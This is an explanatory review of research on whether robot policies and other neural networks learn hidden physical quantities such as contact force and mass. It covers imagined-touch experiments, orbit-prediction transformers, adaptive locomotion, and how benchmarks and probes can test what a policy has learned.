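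*How predictive is grip force control* examined GL, one of the three people in Miall's study, as she moved a held object up, down and sideways. It concluded that people need at least occasional feedback from touch or limb sense to predict how hard to grip during a movement. The people with numb fingers timed their grip well, but they could feel objects until shortly before the test.

All of these people had years of experience with touch. Even GL had 31 years to learn what a heavy pan or a slippery glass feels like, and what each looks like when someone lifts it. Despite this experience, the person whose loss was most recent took about two years to regain much of her control. A policy trained without touch has never had such experience. Its demonstrators have, but the policy receives only the movements they chose.

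None of these studies includes someone born without touch, who would be a closer human comparison. The studies are good evidence that sight can maintain a skill a person learned with touch, but weak evidence that a person can learn it by sight alone.

### Judging weight from someone else's lift

People can also estimate an object's weight by watching another person lift it, which is closer to the position of a policy that learns from recordings. In a typical experiment, Maguinness, Setti and colleagues (2013), in *Does that look heavy to you?*, showed younger and older adults videos of an actor lifting a small box of 50 to 900 grams or a large one of 3 to 18 kilograms. Viewers chose among four answers, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

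In *Development of visual perception of others' actions*, Sciutti, Patanè and Sandini (2019) gave a task of this kind to 63 children aged 6 to 10 and 21 adults. The six-year-olds could tell different weights apart, but even the ten-year-olds were less accurate than the adults. A child's height predicted accuracy better than age did. Sciutti and colleagues discuss this as a possible sign that learning to move and learning to interpret other people's movements are linked.

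If the link is real, practice at lifting should improve weight judgments. *Sensorimotor expertise influences perceptual weight judgments during observation of a sport-specific gesture* tested this with videos of a barbell lift. Powerlifters judged the weight more accurately than non-experts when the bar was at 80% or 90% of the actor's maximum. At 100% the groups did equally well, probably because the actor visibly trembled. However, accuracy did not correlate with years of experience or with how much the viewers could lift, though one might expect it to if practice were the cause.

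*Observation of Both Skilled and Erroneous Object Lifting* used two objects that looked identical but had different weights, and found that watching someone else's lift can help people better prepare the force for their own. The paper also notes that skilled lifts tend to take about the same time whatever the object weighs, which removes an obvious cue to its weight. Robot demonstrations lack a similar cue when the object never slips.

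These viewers, like the patients, had handled objects all their lives. They could match the movement on the screen to loads they had felt. Their success therefore shows that a film of someone lifting an object contains information about its weight, but not that a person could learn to judge weight from films alone.

### Touch imagined from a camera

Robot experiments can control what experience a policy has had. Zhang, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining the Sense of Touch*, built TacImag, a system that trains with a touch sensor and runs without one. It works in four steps:

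1. People demonstrate a task with a robot that has cameras and a GelSight sensor on one finger. GelSight is a soft pad with a camera inside that films how the pad deforms.
2. A network learns to predict the touch reading from the camera image and the robot's joint readings. The researchers then freeze it.
3. A policy learns the task from the image, the joint readings and the predicted touch reading.
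4. The researchers replace the sensor with a dummy finger of the same shape and run the policy, still with predicted touch.

The experiments used two kinds of touch reading. One was a picture from inside the pad, which shows surface texture, and the other was a force map, a grid of estimated pressing and sliding forces across the pad. The plain policy received only images and joint readings. Each entry below is the number of successes in 15 trials on a real arm.

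| Task and camera | Plain policy | With imagined force map | With imagined touch picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw in a light bulb, wrist camera | 4 | 13 | 5 |
| Wipe a whiteboard, wrist camera | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Insert a belt, wrist camera | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Sort golf and ping-pong balls, wrist camera | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Sort golf and ping-pong balls, front camera | 4 | 5 | 5 |

On the three tasks that depend on contact, the imagined force map raised success from 8 of 45 trials to 28 of 45, an average gain of 44.4 percentage points. The combined gain is far too large to be chance, though the gain on the belt task alone could be.

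The effect was much smaller in simulation. Across five contact tasks, with up to 1,500 attempts per policy on each, a real force map raised success by an average of 4.9 percentage points and an imagined one raised it by 4.0. On gear assembly, both lowered success, from 60.7% to 57.8% with the real map and 58.7% with the imagined one.

Zhang and colleagues did not test a policy with real touch on the physical robot, so the real-world results do not show how much of the benefit of real touch is recovered by imagined touch. The gain was large partly because the plain policy failed more than 80% of the time, which left a lot of room for improvement.

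The researchers checked the imagined force maps in simulation by comparing the directions of the predicted and true forces. The average cosine similarity was 0.89 (1 is a perfect match), which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees. Cosine similarity doesn't measure size, so the score would be the same if every predicted force were half the true one. The network may therefore have predicted where and in which direction the finger was pushing, but not how hard.

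### Why an estimate from the same image can help

An imagined touch reading adds no information about the scene beyond what the plain policy already has, because the network computes it from the policy's own inputs and random noise. The same limit applies to a policy's activations.

A gain must then come from training. The network trained on touch learned to extract information that the plain policy did not, even though the plain policy's inputs contained it.

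This is plausible because the imagining network gets more guidance from each frame than the plain policy does. A simulated camera image contains 196,608 numbers, and the plain policy must learn which ones matter from a few dozen demonstrations, guided only by the movement the demonstrator made at each moment. The imagining network is trained to match 420 measured forces in every frame. If the rim of a bulb shifts by two pixels as it catches the thread, the demonstrated movement may hardly change, but many of the forces change.

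The clearest case is ball sorting with the wrist camera, which shows some of the surface detail that distinguishes a golf ball from a ping-pong ball. The plain policy sorted 5 of 15 balls correctly, compared with 11 when an imagined touch picture was used. With the front camera, which barely shows the surface, the same method produced only one more successful trial.

One simulated result seems to conflict with this. The front camera was again not supposed to show the balls' texture, yet imagined touch images raised the sorting score from 56.1% to 59.7%, and in one example they showed a golf ball's dimples. The inputs must have contained some other clue. If the simulator kept the balls' real sizes and the joint readings included the gripper's opening, the policy may have identified the ball by its width, without seeing or feeling its surface. A standard golf ball is almost 3 millimetres wider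 than a ping-pong ball.

It is less clear that touch data was necessary. Any extra network might help a policy, for example by directing it to the area around the fingers. The imagined touch pictures are partial evidence against this, because they came from a similar network and did not help with the belt or the whiteboard. But the force map is much smaller than the picture, and a smaller input may be easier to learn from. Parés-Morlans and colleagues more than quadrupled π0.5's success at pushing a button by changing only the training schedule, so a plain policy can improve a great deal without touch data.

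Two more policies would help show where TacImag's improvement comes from. For one, the researchers could train the imagining network on touch readings shuffled between moments of the same task, which keeps the input the same size but breaks its link with contact. For the other, they could train the network to predict something visible, such as the position of the fingertips. If either policy did as well as TacImag, the improvement would not depend on having learned about touch.

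TacImag makes the comparison that matters most here, between a policy trained with touch and one trained without it, when neither receives touch input in use. Other systems use touch data to train a policy's internal activations directly, which, as Zhang and colleagues note, makes the contribution of touch hard to separate from everything else in the policy's weights. TacImag's imagined readings can be inspected, changed or removed.

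### Contact drawn into the image

*Visible Touch* (Dogan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that sounds similar but needs a different interpretation. The method draws contact onto the camera image as coloured arrows at the robot's fingers, with longer arrows for stronger contact. This raised π0.5's success rate by about 30 percentage points, averaged over four real tasks.

On the real robot, the arrows come from a magnetic touch sensor in each finger, in which contact pushes small magnets towards or away from a detector. In simulation, they come from the contact forces the simulator computes. The policy therefore receives new information about the scene while it runs, so its improvement does not show that it had overlooked anything in the original images.

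The form in which a policy receives contact information can affect how well it performs. Dogan and colleagues trained a small policy on the simulated LIBERO tasks with two cameras. Its average success was about 77% with plain images and 92.5% when the images included one arrow per finger to show contact forces. When they instead added the forces to the joint readings as 12 numbers, success fell to about 71%. Adding a direct measurement of contact can therefore make a policy worse, so a failed attempt to add force does not prove that force was irrelevant.

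The arrows also mark where the fingers are, even when they touch nothing. This might help by itself, but it is unlikely to be the main reason the arrows help. Another version replaced them with two bars at fixed places in the image, with heights that showed only the strength of contact, and success was still 91%.

A simple extension would be to draw the arrows from an estimate computed from the camera images instead of from the sensor readings, which would connect this work with TacImag. If the gain remained, the camera images already contained enough information about contact.

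### Touch in place of a wrist camera

The reverse swap, using touch sensors in place of a camera near the hand, tests what that camera contributes. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) trained policies on the same demonstrations with and without a wrist camera, and with and without touch-sensing pads on the fingers. Every policy also used two other cameras. The table gives success rates over 60 trials each.

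| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 21.7% | 50.0% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Insert a plug | 15.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 21.7% | 46.7% | 71.7% | 65.0% |

Touch did better than the wrist camera on all three tasks, though the difference on the plug task could be due to chance. On simpler tasks, such as placing a block in a box, adding touch to a full set of cameras made little or no reliable difference.

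The wrist camera and the touch pads often seem to provide the same information, such as whether the fingers have closed on the marker. Touch raised the success rate on the bag task by 60 points without the camera but by only 22 with it, although part of this difference may be because the camera had already raised the success rate, leaving less room for improvement.

In the whiteboard task, the team also recorded whether the robot picked up the eraser. When it did, the policy with a wrist camera but no touch went on to wipe the board in 28 of 31 trials, and the policy with both did so in 39 of 42. Without the wrist camera, the policy with no touch wiped the board in 13 of 23 trials, and the policy with touch in 43 of 48. Once the eraser was in the gripper, a close view seems to have been about as useful as touch for keeping it on the board. The comparison is loose because each policy picked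 up the eraser in different trials, and wiping half of the marks counted as success.

Adding a wrist camera to a policy with touch lowered success on two tasks, though the drops were small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, the cause lies in training, because another camera cannot remove information from the policy's inputs. TacImag's gains also came without any new information, so success rates reflect what a policy has learned to use as well as what its sensors provide.

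Yang, Tangri and colleagues used one robot and one type of sensor. They trained each policy with a single random seed, so repeating the training could change some of the smaller differences.

### A distance sensor in place of skin

Some tasks that seem to need touch need only the location of contact. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Sensor Substitution for Non-Prehensile Manipulation*, Ozdamar, Sirintuna and Ajoudani (2025) started with a wheeled robot that pushes boxes and other objects across the floor. A pressure-sensitive skin on the robot's front detected where the object touched it, and a hand-written controller used that location to steer.

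One experiment replaced the robot's skin with a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. Software divides the area in front of the robot into columns, one for each sensing element of the old skin, and finds the nearest point in each. A network trained in simulation uses the recent history of these distances to predict where the object touches the robot and whether it touches at a point, along a line or not at all. The same network worked with a colour-and-depth camera without further training.

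The network does not predict force, and the controller does not need it. In normal pushing, the robot's sideways speed is its forward speed multiplied by a factor that grows with the distance between the contact and the middle of the robot's front. If the object touches near the right edge, the robot moves to the right until the object is near the middle again. The rule does not include mass, friction or pressure, but they affect how the object moves, and the robot responds to that movement.

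The LiDAR also handled objects that the skin could not. The skin responds only above a certain pressure, so it was unreliable with light or soft objects, while a laser can locate them without any pressure. Ozdamar and colleagues report that pushing with the LiDAR was comparable to pushing with the skin and sometimes better. This strongly supports replacing touch when the task depends on geometry, but it doesn't show whether the LiDAR could measure how hard the robot is pushing.

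### Fast slips and repainted cups

A successful substitution shows that the replacement provided enough information for the task under the test conditions. If the replacement is computed from the policy's own inputs, as in TacImag, success also shows that the policy without it left some of that information unused. Success does not show that the policy now estimates force, because knowing when and where contact happens is enough for many tasks.

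A substitute for a sense can contain the right information and still fail because the robot uses it too late. Zhang and Deng note that human touch corrects a slipping grip within about 100 milliseconds, before vision registers the slip. A typical vision-language-action model takes 50 to 300 milliseconds to compute its next movements, then carries them out for perhaps half a second or more without processing new images.

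Suppose a robot grips a 600-gram cup between two fingers, each pressing with 3 newtons, and the coefficient of friction is 0.5. Friction supports only 3 newtons of the cup's 5.9-newton weight, so the cup slides down with an acceleration of 4.8 metres per second squared. After 100 milliseconds it has slipped 2.4 centimetres, and a tighter grip can still stop it. After half a second it would have fallen 60 centimetres and left the gripper long before, though the camera may have filmed the whole slide.

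A substitute can also learn the wrong cue. Suppose someone trains a system like TacImag on the heavy blue cups and light white ones. During a lift, a real touch sensor on each finger measures a downward drag equal to half the cup's weight, which is 2.9 newtons for a blue cup and 1.0 for a white one. The imagining network can predict these readings perfectly from the cup's colour. The policy then performs as well with imagined touch as with real touch, and a probe can read the cup's weight from the imagined force map.

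After someone repaints the cups, the robot grips a heavy white one with 3 newtons per finger. A real sensor would register 1.5 newtons of drag, the most that friction allows, and the start of a slip. The imagined reading may still be 1.0 newton, the normal value for a white cup, which would not prompt the policy to tighten its grip. The network could avoid this error by using the visible slide or the sag of the soft fingers, but its training did not require it to use either.

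Zhang and colleagues varied how loose the bulb was and what was written on the whiteboard, but they did not report tests with changed weights or friction. A stronger test would have the robot lift a closed carton filled to different levels, with real touch, with imagined touch and with neither. If the imagined force changed with the fill level in the same way as the real force, the network would have learned to infer the load from vision.

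## Has training on one kind of data produced hidden physical quantities elsewhere?

It has in some cases. Networks trained in simulation to turn a cube in a robot hand, or to walk over rough ground, learned about size, load and terrain without receiving that information as input. But a network trained on the positions of planets predicted their orbits almost perfectly and still got the force of gravity wrong. Researchers know every mass and force in these simulations exactly, so they can more easily tell when a network has learned a quantity it never observed.

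### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model learned to predict the next positions of a star and up to ten planets from their earlier positions, recorded at regular intervals. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

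The team then tested whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, using a method they call an inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to settle on when a few examples are consistent with many rules. The method has five steps:

1. Choose the state that should matter. In Newton's mechanics, this is the relative position, the relative velocity and the masses.
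2. Create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the correct answer is a different weighted sum of the components of the state.
3. Train a separate copy of the network further on each dataset.
4. Collect the copies' predictions for the same new inputs, and measure how far apart the predictions are for each pair of inputs.
5. Repeat this with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the distances.

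If two moments in different solar systems have the same state, any function of the state has the same value for both, so a copy that predicts 3 for one and 9 for the other must be relying on something besides the state. The transformer gave different answers for very similar states, and it also gave similar answers when the states were far apart.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the network further to predict forces. For the planets of our solar system, they gave it the correct force at 1% of the positions, and it predicted the rest poorly. They had scaled each planet's forces so that the largest had a length of 1, which removed the effect of the planet's mass. For a nearly circular orbit, the correct answer was therefore just an arrow of almost constant length pointing at the sun.

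In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, and none was Newton's F = Gm₁m₂/r². Three of them, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), left out the distance r. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time. The team concludes that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. That conclusion may be too strong, because a search that has to return a short formula will return an odd one when the predictions follow no simple law.

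One objection is that the orbits barely reveal a planet's mass. The star pulls a planet of mass m with a force GMm/r², where M is the star's mass, so the planet accelerates at GM/r². A planet ten times heavier is pulled ten times as hard and follows the same path. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on one another, which could have revealed their masses, so no network could calculate the force from these positions alone.

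The team partly allowed for this by including two correct forces from each test system in the training data. One is enough in principle, because it determines GMm for that system. For example, if the force is 2 units at distance 3, then GMm is 18, so the force at distance 6 is 18/36, or 0.5 units.

They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies in such a pair move noticeably around a shared centre, and if one is three times as far from it as the other, it has a third of the mass. The paths therefore contain information about both masses, but the network still failed, and the search returned F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

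A test with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn only what they need to predict the next step in their data. Networks trained on lists of moves chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. When one was trained further to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that still allowed the right set of legal moves.

### Three changes to the network

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure on orbits to three missing biases and add them one at a time.

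The first is spatial smoothness. Vafa's network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own list of random numbers, so neighbouring positions had nothing in common until training connected them. A linear probe of the trained network explained only 86% of the variation in the bins' true positions, and a network that places planets poorly cannot calculate distances well. On a simpler dataset of sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the unexplained share was roughly 0.52 × V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of data. Halving the number of bins cuts this share by about 60%, and doubling the data cuts it by about 55%. Using coordinates instead of bins avoids the problem.

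Direct coordinates cause a new problem, because small errors grow as the network predicts each position from its own earlier predictions. Some simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct errors. This bias, which the team calls spatial stability, made the predictions more accurate than those of the networks with bins.

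Forces appeared clearly only with the third bias, temporal locality, which limits the network to the last two positions. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_before + aΔt²

where a is the acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. In the team's units, a planet at distance 1 has an acceleration of 1, and Δt is 0.2, so the straight-line guess misses by about 0.04 units. To correct it, the network has to calculate something proportional to the force. With 100 past positions, it can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve instead.

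The team measured this with linear probes on many of the network's internal activations and reported the best score for each quantity.

| Past positions | Share of variation in force explained | Share of variation in ellipse parameters explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | About 99.8% |

The network that fitted ellipses made more accurate predictions than the other network but represented force less precisely, so anyone choosing between them by prediction error would have picked it.

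The force in this experiment was not really hidden, though, because it depended only on the planet's visible position. Every simulated star had the same pull, with GM set to 1. In Vafa's data the star's mass varied, and a network limited to two positions could not learn it, because calculating the planet's acceleration takes three.

### Turning a cube in a robot hand

Robot policies trained in simulation have learned quantities that are hidden in this stricter sense. The simulator draws new values for properties such as mass and friction for each attempt, as in the RoboTwin-Phys benchmark. A policy with memory can then infer these values from what has happened so far in the attempt. Engineers call this online system identification. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) distinguishes explicit methods, which estimate physical parameters, from implicit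 ones, which infer a summary of the conditions from recent history.

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a policy at OpenAI to turn a block in a five-fingered robot hand. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. The simulator varied the block's size by 5% either way, its mass by 50% and friction by 30%. The policy received the positions of the fingertips and the block, and how far the block had to turn, but no touch readings or physical properties.

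After five seconds of handling, the policy's memory was enough to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, although the policy had not been trained to predict size. On the real hand, the policy made a median of 13 successful rotations in a row, compared with 3 or 3.5 for a policy without memory, depending on the training set-up, and 2 for one with memory but trained without varied physics. Each median comes from only ten trials. In simulation, when the physics did not vary, a policy without memory learned as fast and did as well as one with it. These results suggest that memory helps by letting the policy infer physical properties that vary.

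In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained small networks to predict from the policy's memory whether a property was above or below average. At the start of an attempt, the predictions were close to chance. Within a few seconds, they were right more than 80% of the time for the cube's size but only 50% to 60% for its mass.

Akkaya and colleagues think mass matters less to the policy than size, because a larger cube makes it harder to turn a face, while a heavier one changes little. A second policy, which tossed a plain block around to turn it, held more information about mass. This fits their explanation if mass matters more when tossing, but tossing may also make mass easier to infer, and the comparison does not separate the two.

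They also compared four block-turning policies trained with increasingly varied physics. Accuracy for size rose from 68% to 75%, 79% and then 83%. The policies trained with more variety had also trained for longer, and a wider range of sizes would make it easier to tell large from small, so variety may not explain the whole increase.

To test whether the policy used its memory, researchers erased that memory partway through 10,000 simulated attempts. The policy immediately flipped the cube more slowly, then sped up again as it gathered new information. This shows that the policy relied on something in its memory, but not that it relied on size or mass in particular.

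### Walking without sight

Many legged robots walk without cameras and infer what the ground is like from sensors in their joints. Researchers often train a "teacher" policy to walk in simulation with access to the true terrain and physics, then train a "student" policy to imitate it from sensor readings alone.

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a student policy to control a four-legged robot using joint sensors and a motion sensor, but no foot sensors. The student had to match the teacher's actions and its internal summary of terrain and contact. The team later trained a decoder on the student's activations, which recovered the shape of the ground and which feet were touching it. They take this as a strong sign that the policy represents its surroundings. This result is less surprising than the cube results because the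 student was trained to reproduce a summary of the same information.

A student with two seconds of memory also strayed 35.5% less than one with 0.02 seconds when a 50-newton force pushed the robot sideways for five seconds. The real robot climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres with a 10-kilogram load despite never having trained with one, though it could have done so without estimating the load.

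*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) gave its teacher 17 true values, including the load, friction and the strength of each motor. A network compressed these values into eight numbers, which the student learned to predict from half a second of commands and sensor readings, including readings from contact switches in the feet. The method relies on the difference between the movement the robot commands and the one it makes. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials with these predictions, 52.1% without them, and 76.2% with the eight numbers computed from the true values.

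Predicting the 17 values themselves worked much worse, with success in 56.5% of trials. Kumar and colleagues point out that different conditions can produce identical observations. Weak motors and a heavy load, for example, can both make the legs sag. A summary only has to indicate the right correction, so a robot can adapt well to a load without a separate estimate of mass.

*Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) found something similar with simulated robots that carried loads along narrow beams. With an 8-kilogram load on an 8-centimetre beam, the robots succeeded in 41.7% of trials when they had no added information about the load. Supervised estimates of the load's effect on the body raised this to 62.0%, and the true values raised it to 78.6%. A learned summary of the dynamics gave 91.7%, and combining it with the supervised estimates gave 95.3%.

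*Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) studies a flying robot whose internal summary changed abruptly when a 100-gram weight was attached to one arm. A decoder that allowed for many possible sets of physical values matched the policy's commands throughout the change, but one that gave a single best estimate did not.

Other policies learned to adapt without being trained to predict hidden quantities. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues, 2020) found that two-legged walking policies could encode physical parameters in their memory. Without varied physics in training, policies with memory overfitted to the simulator and did no better on the real robot than policies without it. In *Blind Bipedal Stair Traversal via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (2021), adding stairs to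 the simulation was enough for a robot to learn to climb them without sight, with no special reward, though memory again seemed necessary.

Imitation can produce the same effect. *RAPTOR* (2025) used imitation to train a single policy to fly many different quadrotors. A linear probe found information about the current quadrotor's dynamics in the policy's memory. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) trained a network to imitate the best possible controller for each of many simulated machines, without telling it how each machine worked. The network performed better when given more of the recent past, up to about 12 time steps. It could learn from these examples because the right action differed from machine to machine.

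| Policy | Trained to predict the hidden quantity? | Evidence that it has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Andrychowicz and colleagues, block | No | Size predicted in 80% of cases |
| Akkaya and colleagues, Rubik's cube | No | Size over 80%, mass 50–60% |
| Siekmann and colleagues, two-legged robot | No | Physical parameters encoded in memory |
| *RAPTOR*, quadrotors | No | Linear probe finds information about dynamics |
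| Lee and colleagues, four-legged robot | Yes, within a summary | Decoder recovers terrain and contact |
| Kumar and colleagues, four-legged robot | Yes, within a summary | Predicted summary raises success from 52.1% to 73.5% |

### Three conditions

One explanation for these results is that a network learns a hidden quantity when that quantity varies in training, changes which output is best, and can be inferred from the network's inputs. The table applies these three conditions to the clearest cases and to the robot from Xu, Zheng and colleagues that sorted identical-looking boxes by weight.

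| Quantity | Varied? | Changed the best output? | Could be inferred? | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the Rubik's cube | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mass of the Rubik's cube | Yes | Slightly | Unclear | Barely |
| Box weight, with past commands as input | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, 41 of 46 sorted correctly |
| Box weight, without them | Yes | Yes | Apparently not | No, about chance |
| Planet's mass, main orbit data | Yes | Hardly | Hardly | No |
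| Masses of two similar bodies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |

In the last row, all three conditions held, but the network still failed to recover the law of force. Liu's results suggest this is because a network can predict the next position by continuing a curve, without calculating a force. A fourth condition is therefore that no easier substitute for the hidden quantity works equally well in training. The robot-hand simulators met this condition for mass by choosing it at random, independently of everything the policy could observe at the start.

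Even four conditions may not be enough. Lee and colleagues trained a network with 0.4 seconds of memory directly from rewards, and it did not learn to balance. The same network succeeded when it was trained with a teacher. The information was available and useful in both cases, but rewards alone were too weak a training signal.

### How ordinary demonstrations compare

Ordinary robot demonstrations meet most of these conditions poorly. Objects vary in mass, but their mass usually varies with their kind, size or material, so a policy can rely on appearance instead of learning mass. The throwing benchmark PhyDEX is an exception.

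Mass also has little effect on the recorded actions when one firm grip works for every object. Suppose people lift heavy objects at an average of 19 centimetres per second and light ones at 20, and their speed otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 5. If half the objects are heavy, mass explains only 0.25/25.25, or about 1%, of the variance in speed, so a policy that learned mass perfectly could reduce its squared error in predicting speed by at most about 1%. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a robot that grips a heavy object too weakly can drop it and lose the reward.

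Most vision-language-action models also lack the necessary history, whereas the cube policies gathered information over several seconds and Kumar's robot over half a second.

Demonstrators who always grip firmly also never show what happens after a wrong estimate. Kumar and colleagues let the student control the simulated robot using its own poor predictions during training, and used the resulting stumbles as data. *Feeling Through the Load* (2026) uses a similar method for a four-legged robot that carries loads, because errors in the estimate change how it moves.

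None of this rules out learning mass from human demonstrations, as the box-sorting robot did when it received its past commands.

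## How can one check what a policy has learned?

To check whether a policy has learned mass, experimenters can change an object's mass without changing its appearance, change its appearance without changing its mass, and measure how hard the robot grips each time. A success rate or a probe result alone cannot show this, because either can be the same for a policy that has learned mass and for one that relies on something correlated with mass in training.

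### What success rates leave undecided

Chen and colleagues make this argument about success rates at length in their position paper. They divide a policy's work into two parts. Semantic mapping identifies the objects and the goal, and physical action decision chooses movements that suit the objects' mass, friction and shape. If z_sem is the semantic information and z_phys the physical information, the policy's actions a follow π(a | z_sem, z_phys). Chen and colleagues say that claims about vision-language-action models depend on an assumption that nobody has tested separately:

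π(a | z_sem, z_phys) ≈ π(a | z_sem)

In words, once the robot knows what the objects are and what to do with them, knowing the physics would hardly change its movements.

They argue that current benchmarks leave three things undetermined:

1. **Attribution.** A robot can succeed because it recognised the task, because it handled the physics, or because the test closely resembled its training. Scoring the reach, the grasp and the lift separately shows where a robot fails, but not why.
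2. **Source.** Even if a policy does handle new physics, the score does not show whether that ability came from images and text or from robot data. Researchers usually count an object as new if it is missing from the robot data, although the pretraining data may include many pictures of it.
3. **Representation.** Robot training may damage abilities that the pretrained network had, such as recognising an impossible instruction. Benchmarks contain only instructions that a robot can carry out, so they cannot reveal the loss.

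Chen and colleagues give RT-2 as one example. Its developers saw it approach the right object but fail to control a rolling pen or allow for a banana's centre of mass, and concluded that it needed more robot data. Chen and colleagues find that plausible, but point out that the same failures would occur if semantic knowledge were not enough to choose physical actions.

The third problem limits benchmarks rather than research in general. Xu observed a change of this kind by comparing probes of each policy with probes of the model it was built from.

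Chen and colleagues propose a test in which experimenters first keep the physical conditions fixed and change what the instruction means. They then keep the instruction and the kind of object fixed and change the pose, surface or dynamics, so that success requires a different movement. Chen and colleagues particularly recommend instructions that mention properties images cannot show, as in "the heavier cup". The experimenters would record separately whether the robot chose the right cup and whether it handled that cup correctly. The test does not require access to the policy's activations.

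The design is sound, but the cup example needs a change. If two closed cups look identical, no policy can detect which is heavier before the robot touches them, so a wrong choice would not show that the policy had failed to learn what "heavier" means. The robot would first have to lift both cups, or the instruction would have to identify the full one. Xu's test with "the full carton of milk" resembles the second option. It also shows how hard it is to change only one factor, because changing the word for the weight also changes the instruction's wording, and one policy slowed down for any new wording.

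### Can images and text teach mass?

Chen and colleagues also make the stronger claim that what a network learns from images and text "cannot, in principle, encode" physical properties, because the training data contains no results of interaction.

A network can learn from product pages and recipes that a cast-iron pan weighs more than a plastic bowl, because people weigh things and write down the results.

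There is direct evidence that models learn such things. In *PhysQuantAgent*, Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026) filmed about 300 everyday objects, recorded their masses (from about 1 gram to 5 kilograms), and had general-purpose vision-language models estimate each mass from the images. Each object's score was the smaller of the true and estimated masses divided by the larger, so a perfect estimate scores 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.78, which for a 100-gram object means an estimate of 78 or 128 grams. Drawing a box around the object raised the average to 0.81. These models may also have learned from video, so the result is not a clean test of the claim about still images and text.

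*SiPhy* (Le, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) shows how knowledge from text can help. The system divides the object in a single image into parts, proposes materials for each part, and combines each material's known density with an estimate of volume. If it gives a point on a pan's surface a 70% chance of being steel and a 30% chance of being aluminium, the estimated density there is 0.7 × 7,800 + 0.3 × 2,700 = 6,270 kilograms per cubic metre, which is a sensible average but not the density of either metal.

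The part of the claim that holds up concerns differences between objects that look the same. The variance of mass m, given an object's name and appearance o, splits into two terms:

Var(m) = Var(E[m | o]) + E[Var(m | o)]

The first term is the variation between kinds of object, which a network can learn from images and text. The second is the variation among objects with the same name and appearance, which a network cannot predict from any amount of such data. Suppose half the objects in a kitchen are 20-gram sponges and half are sealed cartons that are equally likely to be empty, at 30 grams, or full, at 300 grams. The two terms are then about 5,256 and 9,113 square grams. A model that made the best possible predictions from name and appearance would explain 37% of the variance in mass but could not distinguish full cartons from empty ones.

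The argument about success rates holds even if the stronger claim is false, and if anything it matters more in that case. A policy that has learned the typical mass of each kind of object will often succeed, and a probe will find information about mass in it, even if the policy never responds to the weight of the object it is holding.

### Underspecification

The training data may also not determine which of several cues a network will use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the training conditions. Those models may behave very differently under other conditions.

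One example is a forecast made early in an epidemic. In a standard model, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the rate is 0.2 per day. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is also 0.2, so one cannot tell the two apart from early case counts. But with the first pair of values, about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and with the second, less than 5%.

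The same thing happens with neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices during training. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

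If training is underspecified, two runs on the blue and white cups could produce policies that rely on different cues. If the recordings show soft fingers sagging under the heavy cups, one policy might rely mainly on the sag and another on the colour. If the images contain no sign of weight except colour, every policy will rely on colour. D'Amour and colleagues call the second case a structural failure, and choosing among training runs cannot fix it.

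Testing policies from several training runs on repainted cups can help distinguish these cases. If some policies grip correctly and others do not, the training did not determine which cue a policy uses. If all of them fail, the images may not show the sag, or the training procedure may consistently lead policies to rely on colour.

One successful test on repainted cups would not be conclusive either. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that a model can do well under new conditions by accident and still fail under others.

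### Lie detectors that tracked obedience

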